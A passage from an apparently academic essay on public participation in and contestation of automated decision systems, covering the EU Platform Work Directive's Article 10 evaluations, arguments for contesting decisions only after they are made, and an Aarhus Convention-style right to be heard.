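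The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), goes further than any of these EU rules. When a delivery platform assesses how its automated systems affect data protection, it must seek the views of the couriers and their representatives, whereas the GDPR requires this only "where appropriate". The platform must also inform and consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to lead to the introduction of such systems or to substantial changes in their use. The representatives may bring in an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is reasonable.

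Article 10 then requires the platform to evaluate how decisions by its automated systems affect the people who work through it. The platform must do this at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety and health at work, notes that platforms need enough staff for this. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination at work, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, including, if appropriate, changing the system or ceasing to use it.

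Suppose an evaluation finds that couriers over 55 get a third fewer of the best-paid evening shifts than younger couriers who work just as well. The couriers may not have complained, since none of them can see how the app treats the others. The platform must still act, and may have to stop using the software that assigns shifts.

Article 10 is the strongest counterexample to the view that the law on contesting AI decisions only corrects individual results. The evaluation it requires takes place after launch but is repeated, so it also precedes the system's next two years of decisions. It examines the system's effect on everyone and can lead to the system being discontinued. An individual review under the same directive can also lead to changes in the system, but only after somebody has asked for a review.

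Article 10 still does not provide a veto. The platform evaluates its own software and makes the first decision on whether withdrawal is appropriate. The directive gives the role in the evaluation to workers' representatives, who may have little contact with self-employed couriers. If the platform does too little, the representatives will at least have the results, which they can take to an authority or use to support a claim in court.

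It will take time to see how well this works. Several member states were behind schedule with their national rules, and even where the rules were on time, a platform could wait until late 2028 to do its first evaluation. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024) gives 2 December 2029 as the deadline for reviewing the directive, so the Commission may have only one round of evaluations to examine.

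### The case for waiting, and the replies

Much of the law allows objections only after a decision has been made, and there are good reasons for this. Participation takes time, and the delay can hurt the people it is meant to protect. If new software would pay benefits three weeks sooner, claimants who are short of money would keep waiting those extra weeks during a six-month consultation. Verfassungsblog, which supports earlier and broader contestation, accepts that the transparency it calls for would slow innovation.

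Consultations can also favour people with the time and money to attend. Software companies can send specialists to every hearing, while a single parent on benefits probably can't attend one. The organiser also usually chooses whom to invite. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* observes that most stakeholder participation is occasional, because project teams have limited access to stakeholders, little funding and only a vague idea of who they are. A poor consultation may be worse than none if the agency later cites it as proof that claimants agreed.

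Many harms are also hard to foresee. Hirsbrunner and colleagues discuss the Collingridge dilemma, named after the writer of a 1982 book on controlling technology. A new technology is easy to change before anyone knows its effects, but expensive to change by the time they are clear. Their example is YouTube, which designed its recommendations to increase the time people spent watching. Researchers and journalists only later found that they favoured increasingly extreme videos. A panel of viewers asked in advance would probably have welcomed better recommendations.

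Finally, elected bodies have the best claim to decide which uses of AI are acceptable. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that rules on AI should come from institutions the public already accepts as authoritative. If a parliament has authorised software to look for benefit fraud, giving claimants a veto would let a small group with an interest in the result overrule parliament.

The argument from democracy is strong where a parliament has made the decision itself. But a parliament usually authorises an agency to fight fraud, and an official later chooses the software, the data and the threshold. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites work by the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron on agencies that in effect make rules by adjusting a model rather than by consulting the public. In such cases, no elected body has considered the objection, and hearing the claimants would add to democratic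 control.

The Collingridge dilemma also counts against waiting, since a fault discovered late may be too expensive to fix. And some harms are easy to predict. Suppose 1,000 of an agency's 100,000 claimants cheat and, according to the seller's documentation, the software catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants. It will flag 900 cheats and 3,960 honest people, so more than four in five of the people it flags will be honest. Anyone with these figures could raise this before launch and ask what will happen to the 3,960. Repeated evaluations, as in the Platform Work Directive, are a sensible way to deal with effects that nobody could have predicted.

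Capture and delay are much better arguments against a veto than against a right to be heard. An environmental treaty, the Aarhus Convention of 1998, already provides such a right. The EU and most European countries belong to it. It requires public participation in decisions on projects such as power stations and large waste plants "when all options are open". The authority must take due account of the result but can still approve the project. People with a sufficient interest, and environmental organisations, can ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful.

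A similar rule for AI could cover only high-risk systems that public bodies use, which would limit the cost. The benefits agency would have to publish its assessment, wait perhaps eight weeks and reply to the main objections. If it ignored the tenants' association, a court could make it reconsider before the fraud software flagged any claimants, though the court could not decide for the agency whether the software was a good idea.
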